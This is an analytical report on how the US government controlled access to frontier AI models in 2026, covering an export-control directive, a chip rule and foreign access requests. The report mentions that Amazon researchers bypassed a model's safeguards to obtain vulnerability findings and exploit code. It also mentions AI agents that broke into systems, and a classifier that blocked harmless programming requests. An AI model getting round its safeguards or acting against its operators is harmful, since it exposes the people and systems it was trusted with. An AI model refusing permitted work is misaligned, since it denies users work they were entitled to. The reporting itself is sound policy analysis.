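The next agreement was public but even less binding. On 29 September, NDTV Profit reported, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through strong internal controls, with dedicated teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

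The accord gives the state none of the five powers. The companies check themselves, and the reported terms don't let an official delay a model or see it early. The accord fits Trump's public opposition to slowing AI, but his officials' conduct since June fits the secret framework.

The companies met the government again at the start of December to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, they promised to have internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the year. They want the independent committee that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

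On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The Russian newspaper report *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (Vedomosti, 2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defends the designation of Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too.

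The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it. Its report is therefore due at about the end of January, when the companies want their committee to hold its first meeting. The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

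Vedomosti, citing Axios, reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The NSA director must consult the head of that office, among other officials, before designating a covered model. For now, Clayton therefore has a formal part in the existing procedure while also preparing the recommendations on federal oversight and supervising the intelligence agencies that want to use the models. This may speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer people able to object.

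### The case for state control, and the case against

Supporters of state control can point to the danger to the public. A company that releases a Mythos-class model exposes hospitals, banks and governments that never agreed to the risk, and it would pay only part of the cost of an attack. It must also consider its competitors and shareholders. Even Conner accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. He objects to the lack of rules, and his objection holds even if the danger is real, because a government can have emergency powers and still publish the conditions for using them.

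Second, a head start for defenders lasts only months, and officials may know better than a software company which power plant or payment system most needs protection. They can also arrange for rivals to share what they find, which is the purpose of the Treasury's clearinghouse. But the state also uses the model and has its own interests. The White House opposed access for 70 new organisations partly to protect its own computing capacity, and was willing to make other defenders wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad, which would defeat the purpose of control as a way to stay ahead of China.

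The argument from democracy applies most directly to war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defence, as the government did at first.

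Michael replies that the Pentagon also depends on the tools its contractors use. If a missile manufacturer relies on Claude and Anthropic's terms forbid the work, ending the Pentagon's own contract doesn't solve the problem. This argument would justify a rule for the affected weapons work, which is close to what remains after the two court rulings.

Democratic authority also includes Congress, which has not authorised the government to approve new models. Defenders of the current arrangement can answer that voluntary agreements need no statute, but how willing the companies are is disputed. Anthropic complied in June without going to court, and OpenAI publicly regretted the delay it accepted.

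Secret criteria make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party's national committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the Democrats, or that delays a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened. But the order lets officials help choose who receives a model early, and without a published list or reasons for each choice, outsiders could not show that the choices were fair.

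The claim that the government used its powers to punish a critic has stronger support, because a federal judge examined the record and found that it had. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about why the government acted, though lawyers describe the facts before both courts as the same. Whichever court is right, other companies have a reason to be careful about what they say. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

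There is a good case for giving the government some power to delay a dangerous model, but a poor one for how it has used that power. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder to use the power for other purposes, while still letting officials act quickly in an emergency.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, so a restricted release is not by itself a sign of state control. It is more useful to compare what the developer had planned with what happened after the government intervened.

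| Model | Restriction | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations only | Anthropic's |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Withdrawn from all customers | The state barred foreigners, and Anthropic then suspended access for everyone |
| GPT-5.6, June | Small group of partners for 12 days | The state's, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organisations first, then the public with cyber safeguards | Apparently OpenAI's |
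| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Restricted initial access | Unclear |

OpenAI gave its own reasons for restricting GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had limited the full cyber capability to a small group of testers. On 3 September the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A company following its own safety rules would have done much the same without government involvement.

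The state may still have played a part. The administration had just completed its framework when OpenAI gave the first warning, and the release began 27 days later, which would fit within the 30-day review. The timing could easily be a coincidence, because OpenAI was also strengthening its controls during those weeks. A developer that remembers the state's conduct in June may also restrict a model before anyone asks, and the state would then have helped to shape the company's own decision.

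Less is known about Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced it on 30 September, the day after signing the accord, with restricted initial access, according to Business Today. Companies often release a new model in stages because they are short of computing power or want to find faults early, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of government pressure. To settle the question, Google or the government would have to disclose whether the NSA tested the model and whether any official asked for a delay.

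## Export control applied to the use of a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreigners from two commercial AI models. This law requires a government licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology to foreign places or people. Almost none of the users who lost access had ever held a copy of either model. They had sent requests to a server and read the answers, and lawyers disagree about whether that is an export.

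### What can be exported

Foreign customers can get four things from the American AI industry, which differ in how much the customer keeps if the supplier later decides to stop supplying them.

| What the customer gets | What it lets them do | Can the supplier take it back? | US law before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run any model | Not easily | Advanced chips needed a licence for China and some other destinations |
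| Weights | Run one model without its developer | No | A licence rule of January 2025 existed only on paper |
| Answers | Use the text or code in them | No | Some answers might count as controlled technology |
| Hosted access | Ask the model for more answers | Yes, at once | Officials had advised that remote use of software was not an export |

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export, and so is sending a file there, though only some exports need a licence.

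Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an export can also take place inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in her employer's San Francisco office, the employer has exported the file to Canada, which would not be the case if she held a green card.

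BIS usually publishes its rules, but it can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. BIS can therefore act quickly, without anyone outside the Commerce Department checking its reasoning first.

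### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects the press reports of his warning. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, would not discuss the warning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written a report on a way around the safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit.

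On Friday 12 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials by phone about how serious the bypass was. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time the company received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

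The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone that evening because the requirement took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's account may show an email address, a payment card and a location, but none of these proves citizenship. Corporate customers were also hard to check, because American banks and hospitals employ foreigners too. Anthropic might have kept a few vetted organisations connected, but only if each could guarantee that no foreign employee would use the models.

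Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which exempted those organisations' and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick had evidently accepted that a nationality rule was unworkable even inside institutions he trusted. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the less restricted model came back first, perhaps because officials found it easier to trust a hundred known users than the safeguards on a public model.

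Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in return: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

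### Conflicting accounts

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. He gave no facts to support this finding, and the account of the bypass comes from other sources.

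| Question | Officials and advisers, by name | Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence (Lutnick); a bypass that Anthropic refused to fix (David Sacks) | A narrow bypass that exposed nothing other public models could not find | Partly a suspicion of Chinese access |
| What warning did Anthropic get? | A request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Sacks) | A letter without details, and evidence given only verbally | 90 minutes to comply, or hours of pleading |
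| Had the government cleared the release? | No public answer | It had helped to test the safeguards | Yes, according to a person close to the company |

The report of a 90-minute deadline comes from one person familiar with Anthropic, who also told Nolan that the government had not previously mentioned any national security threat. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. The deadline may well be real, since hours of calls can end in a 90-minute ultimatum. But Anthropic cannot have had no warning if officials had pleaded with it for hours.

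The claim about China has less support. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. In a summary a day later, Nolan wrote that the group had used Amazon's bypass, which is a different allegation because the bypass concerned the public model. Semafor later reported American unease about partners with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, which would make the dispute about a customer rather than a break-in. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access during the talks, and that it already prohibits use from China. The eventual settlement also suggests that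 the bypass was the main concern, because a new classifier would do little about a stolen login or an unwelcome partner.

Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Only the later post mentions the exploit code.

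In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the experts Kessler relied on thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. They may have changed their minds during the talks, or they may still have worried about one known flaw in otherwise strong safeguards.

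### The case for the directive

The best defence of the directive is that officials could not have known that Friday, or found out over a weekend, how far the bypass might extend. A company with a large stake in Anthropic, and so with good reason to keep quiet, had reported that a public model's safeguards had failed. The attack tests described earlier show that the model was unusually capable. A shutdown could be reversed later, unlike an attack on a hospital. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to act, which left the government with the tools it already had.

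This defence depends on four claims:

1. A foreign intelligence service could do serious harm with the underlying model.
2. The bypass gave users of Fable 5 that ability.
3. Barring foreign persons would keep such a service out.
4. The harm avoided was greater than the harm to everyone else who lost the model.

The finding of risk is reasonable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an otherwise critical law firm analysis, acknowledges that the models' reported abilities give the finding a factual basis.

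The second is the weakest. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a group of cybersecurity executives and experts took the same view in an open letter on 14 June. According to SC Media, they argued that the bypass had enabled only a review of code for security flaws, which other models could also do. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Officials gave no public evidence for this, while Anthropic's claim is specific enough that a single counterexample would refute it.

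A narrow bypass may lead to a broader one, so a short pause to investigate was defensible. But by the time the controls ended, Anthropic and its outside testers had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. If officials withdrew a model whenever anyone found a narrow bypass, they would have to withdraw every frontier model, since no developer claims to have prevented all narrow bypasses.

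### Nationality as a test of danger

The directive applied to all foreign persons, a category that includes nearly every foreign intelligence officer but consists almost entirely of other people. It treated a nurse in Leeds the same way as a colonel in Beijing. Anthropic's stated policy already denied service to the colonel, so most of the people newly excluded lived in countries that Washington did not consider a threat. A competent spy could still borrow an American identity or set up an American company. An American criminal who knew the bypass would not have needed to do either, because the directive did not apply to him.

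The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, and he could have limited the licence requirement to them. For employees, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct. US arms export rules already do this in part, allowing companies to screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with foreign agents. An AI company could give most employees a light check and thoroughly vet only the few who can copy weights or disable safeguards.

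Vetting takes months, while a nationality rule seems able to start the same evening. That speed was the rule's only practical advantage, and it disappeared when Anthropic could not apply the rule.

### Defenders and foreign employees

The open letter came from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and gained nearly 150 signatures within days. The signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. They considered Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

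The two halves of that complaint are in tension. If several other models do the job about as well, the government gained little by withdrawing these two, but defenders also lost little. Fable 5 already blocked most security work and passed those requests to an older model, which stayed online throughout. The serious loss was to organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair critical software. Stamos was more worried about the future, and told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that officials had set a precedent against defensive research with American models. That was an overstatement, since other American models were unaffected, but a developer could reasonably conclude that blocking a legitimate security request was safer than answering it.

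In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, argues that American strategy had been to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries obtained similar models, so any pause used up some of the time in which defenders had an advantage. He would accept some leakage to attackers to equip more defenders. The strategy works only where people install the fixes, and by May maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

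Allied defenders waited longest for access to the model. Anthropic had announced on 2 June that its Glasswing programme would take in organisations from more than 15 countries, but the exemption of 26 June covered only American ones. Four days later the controls were gone, but Washington still had a say in when the international partners got the model, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

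Anthropic's foreign employees lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein found this ironic because they might have included the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from July 2023 that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Such an order would affect a smaller share, because it would not cover green card holders or citizens, including Americans who had studied abroad. Earlier in the year, officials had reportedly considered a general ban on foreign employees' access to frontier models, but dropped it after companies objected. A Chinese researcher choosing between a job in California and one in Beijing would have reason to worry that officials might revive the idea.

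### What a rival lost

Ferren estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the American ones. The shutdown lasted 18 days, or 7% to 20% of that lead. It could have extended the lead by that much only if it had stopped all Chinese progress, but Chinese companies kept training their own models and could still use any other American models they had found a way to access.

The order could have denied them two narrower things. One was the use of Fable 5 in attacks, but according to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass enabled nothing that a freely available Chinese model could not do. The other was answers from Fable 5 for distillation. Eighteen days without the newest model may have slowed a company that was collecting its answers, but the model had been public for three days before the order, and collection could resume when it became public again.

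The new classifier and Anthropic's promises to the government remained after the pause ended. Both may be worth having, but the government got them by threatening to keep the model offline. It might have got them without a worldwide shutdown by applying the same pressure privately, with a deadline of several days and a written account of the problem. Sacks would answer that officials had tried asking first.

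### Whether the law covers hosted access

The directive was lawful only if the regulations covered the models and letting a person use them counted as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

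The second condition is harder to meet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website. A user of Fable 5 receives the model's answers but not its weights or code.

The government could reply that distillation lets a user work back from a model's answers to the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A skilled person can work back from object code to the source code, slowly and imperfectly, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same logic, a chat with a model should not count as a release just because someone might distil the answers.

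Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. An answer that helps someone build controlled equipment for cyberattacks might itself be controlled technology, and the developer certainly releases it to the user. He called the legal authority plausible on this basis. But he was writing on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, which covers the models themselves rather than any class of answer. His theory would support blocking dangerous answers, which Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to do, but it gives much less support to blocking harmless ones, such as essay help for a student in Copenhagen.

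Congress also had doubts. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote use. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked it, because legislators sometimes pass laws merely to settle an argument. On 18 June two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies and whether the worrying ability was unique to these models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

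The published legal argument is against the government's position on hosted access. The government's case is stronger on weights, because an employee who handles them receives the technology itself. The directive was therefore easiest to defend legally when applied to Anthropic's own researchers, where a lasting ban could have done the most damage to American AI development.

### The November rule on remote use of chips

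In November BIS took a different approach to remote access. Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips can rent them in data centres elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop these companies from getting round the existing restrictions. The announcement is dated 15 November, though the National Law Review (2026) gives the release date as the 16th. The rule took effect on the 19th.

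It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country on a US list of arms-embargoed states. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes about 15,800 units:

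12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold of 760 chips equals 95 servers with eight chips each. With chips twice as powerful, 380 would reach it. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold is far below what a Chinese competitor would need to match them. It is low enough to cover companies that rent chips to train smaller models or to run existing ones on a large scale.

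The rule restricts which customers data centres in other countries can serve. If a Thai company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later wanted to rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, it would need American permission, even though the chips had not moved. It would still need permission if it split the work between connected sites, because BIS adds linked data centres together. An exporter must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Centres that were already serving companies like the Chinese firm's subsidiary have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

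According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre's customer can also trigger the requirement by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, even if the customer is not Chinese. An exception for computing used only to recommend products or content could spare a shopping site or video service.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. American-owned buyers in the first five countries are exempt if the monthly reports are filed, and certain pre-approved entities in the Emirates are also exempt.

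| | June directive | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Confidential letter to one company | Published rule, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| What needs a licence | Giving foreign persons two models | Supplying chips to certain data centres and countries |
| Whom it treats as a risk | Every foreign person | Mainly companies based in or owned from listed countries |
| Threshold | None | 12,000,000 units for data centres |

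The November rule is better lawmaking. Its licence applies to the chip, a physical good that the law has always covered, so the rule does not depend on the claim that renting a computer is an export. A company can tell from the text whether the rule applies to it. Enforcement is the weak point, because BIS depends on foreign data centres to find out who really owns their customers.

### The repealed control on weights

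The same rule repealed the only control BIS had ever written for model weights. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

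Under Trump, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Some lawyers date the repeal to that announcement, but the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. Nobody had ever enforced the weights control, so the repeal changed nothing in daily practice, but it removed the only published standard for when a developer's weights would need a licence. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

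### Which lead the controls protect

Restricting the use of a model in June and deregulating model weights in November seems backwards for a government that fears being overtaken, because access to a hosted model is easier to withdraw. Anthropic ended hosted access within hours, but nobody can recall weights once they have been copied.

If the American lead consists of computing power, the November rule makes sense, because a rival that cannot rent chips will struggle to train a strong model or run one widely, whatever else it obtains. The repeal then matters little. But this theory does not explain the government's action in June, when it interfered with the use of a model and left chips alone.

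The lead may consist of foreign customers who build on American technology. BIS said in November that it wanted to promote the worldwide adoption of that technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Licence requirements for weights hinder this, because an American company may need to copy its model to a data centre in Frankfurt or Tokyo to serve customers there. They also do not prevent theft, because thieves ignore them, and developers have their own reasons to keep their weights from competitors. On this view, the repeal was sensible and the June directive was a mistake, because it showed foreign customers that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Ferren makes the same criticism, arguing that allies will not adopt models whose supply they cannot trust.

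A third explanation, which fits both decisions, is that the administration wants to choose case by case which models reach whom, without binding itself to rules. Companies would know what was restricted under a published control on weights, but a letter leaves them uncertain. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the supposedly voluntary review process. This explanation accounts for the government's power over American companies better than it accounts for any lead over China. In July a think tank counted no new names on the BIS export blacklist after October 2025, a longer pause than any other since 2008, yet BIS had acted against Anthropic within days of a release.

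The June letter and the November rule may not have shared a common theory. The Commerce Department issued the letter without a formal review by other departments, while the rule was, according to BIS, written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Different officials may have been dealing with different problems. If they come to agree that the lead lies in the models, the obvious measure would be to require a licence for sending weights to a short list of countries, with allied data centres exempt. This would cost American companies very little and would cover the one transfer that nobody can reverse. It would not prevent theft, which requires guarding the servers.

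## What foreign governments and regulators could demand, and what they received

The US directive of June 2026 cut off everyone, including foreign governments, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those governments had wanted different things from such models, though officials and journalists usually called them all "access". A ministry might want an explanation of what a model can do, the developer's test records, a chance to run its own tests, or the model itself to protect its networks.

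### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the authority gets | What it can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | An account from the developer or another government | Warn banks, hospitals and ministries | Any way to check the account |
| Documents | Test results, risk assessments, incident records | Compare the developer's claims with its records | Evidence the developer never collected |
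| Supervised testing | Use of the model under agreed conditions | Measure the model's abilities itself | Permission to search real networks |
| Operational use | Continuing use on real systems | Find and fix its own flaws | Control over whether the service continues |

Suppose a health ministry worried about its hospitals learns from a briefing that a new model writes working exploits. It could learn from documents how often the model succeeded in the developer's tests, and confirm that rate with its own tests. It would need operational use of the model to find the flaw in a particular hospital's appointment system.

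Getting more of one kind of access does not automatically bring the others. Testers often need a version of the model without safeguards, and Britain's AISI used one for its December tests. A hospital may need only a security product that delivers a patch. A regulator can hold thousands of documents about a model that its own staff have never used.

In late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the European Commission about break-ins by their AI agents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They later volunteered documents. The EU AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The companies could fairly say they had cooperated, but a regulator deciding whether a company broke the law can't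 rely only on records the company picked.

### Who asked, and who decided

| Who asked | For what | Who decided | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Testing of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Granted | Results within weeks of the April announcement |
| British prime minister's office | Exemption from the June directive | White House | Refused | Less than two weeks |
| The EU, for its cybersecurity agency ENISA | Access to Mythos | Anthropic, while coordinating foreign access with Washington | Access to Mythos 5 for testing | Three months from the model's release |
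| EU AI Office | Documents on safety and security | The Commission, under the AI Act | Replies, reportedly on 24 November | Up to 87 days |
| Canada's AI minister | A discussion | Anthropic | A meeting | Within April |
| Authorities in India, Japan and Australia | No publicly known request for the model | Not applicable | Meetings with their own banks | India and Japan within 17 days |
| Member of a Chinese think tank | Access for Beijing | Anthropic | Refused | Unknown, but before 12 May |

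Britain got the best access, although its AISI has no legal power to require testing and relies on agreements with developers. AISI was useful to Anthropic because its independent results carried more weight than the company's own, and it already had the staff and simulated networks to do the work.

That relationship did not win Britain an exemption from the directive in June. Downing Street asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). AISI needed a few specialists to use the model under controlled conditions, while a national exemption would have covered British companies and citizens too. The White House might have found it easier to exempt a single laboratory, although there is no public evidence that Britain proposed that.

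The EU also took its case to the White House in June. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA only days before the directive. The Next Web describes those talks as unfinished but also lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access. These statements conflict if access means being able to use the model. Anthropic may have accepted the agency into its programme but not yet activated its account, or the article may be wrong.

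On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it" (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The announcement came 93 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first approved partners, and it suggests that ENISA had not used the model before.

It is unclear how much of the delay Washington caused. The directive ended in June, but Washington kept a say in foreign partners' access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the White House. He also said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to roll out only a week earlier. So by September, Washington apparently had no general objection to an EU agency testing a very capable American cyber model. The longer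 wait for Mythos 5 may have had more to do with Anthropic's dispute with the government or the company's own vetting.

Testing a model suits ENISA's advisory role. If the agency finds that Mythos 5 can break a common type of login system, it can warn 27 governments. But it cannot search a Portuguese power company's software by itself, so the company would need its own access to the model or have to wait for someone else to find any flaws.

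Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic officials in April and afterwards praised the company for limiting access to Mythos. He had received a briefing, but his endorsement in effect accepted that most Canadian organisations would not get the model soon. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April. The next day Japan's Financial Services Agency met industry representatives, and they agreed to set up a working group. Australia's bank regulator met banks several times. These countries responded quickly, but with warnings and committees, which need no permission from Anthropic or Washington. Some of their companies may have got the model through the June expansion of Project Glasswing, which would have given those companies a defensive tool without letting their governments test it.

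### The Chinese request

At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos. The company refused. The New York Times reported the exchange on 12 May. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the Chinese government had anything to do with it. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved and directed the request.

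Neither government is neutral. Chinese think tanks often have close ties to the state and can carry messages that officials prefer not to send themselves, which makes the American account plausible. But the American officials did not publish their evidence, and a researcher at a conference might also ask on his own initiative. The refusal is unsurprising, since Anthropic already prohibited use of its models from China and had kept Mythos Preview from almost all of its customers.

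It is not publicly known which kind of access the think-tank member meant. Operational use would have let Chinese agencies search foreign software for flaws as well as their own. A briefing on what the model could do and which common software needed urgent repair would have been much less dangerous. It could also have helped Chinese hospitals, which run some of the same programs as American ones. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is an arrangement for briefings between rivals, and a government can warn a rival about an accident without giving it the model.

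### Supervising banks against a model the supervisor cannot test

Banks and their supervisors were among the first to react because a successful attack on a payment system spreads quickly. Bessent and Powell warned American financial executives on 7 April. At the two officials' urging, several large banks then began testing Mythos Preview, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. The Bank of Canada summoned Canada's major lenders on 8 April. The Bank of England planned to raise the model in the group where it and firms discuss the financial sector's resilience, and in that group's AI taskforce.

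A week after the warning, according to press reports, the US Treasury was still trying to get access to Mythos Preview, though the banks it had sent to the model were already using it. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic for limiting access, but European banks were excluded and faced the same potential attackers as the banks with access. The limits protected European banks from criminals who might have used the model, but also stopped them from using it to find flaws in their own systems first.

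A supervisor that cannot test the model has trouble interpreting what banks report. Suppose two banks each report ten serious flaws. That number depends on how many flaws their software contains and what share of them the search finds:

estimated total = flaws found / share of flaws the search detects

The two banks' reports look the same, with ten flaws found in each, but the second bank is in far more danger. If the first bank's model detects 80% of flaws, its software probably contained about 12 or 13, and two or three remain. If the second bank used an older tool that detects 10%, its software probably contained about 100, and about 90 remain.

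The supervisor could estimate the detection rate through supervised testing, by planting known flaws in a copy of banking software and counting how many the model finds. Without such testing, the supervisor has to rely on the developer's figures. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.2's detection rate on vulnerabilities that were already public, and the rate on a bank's private code could be much lower.

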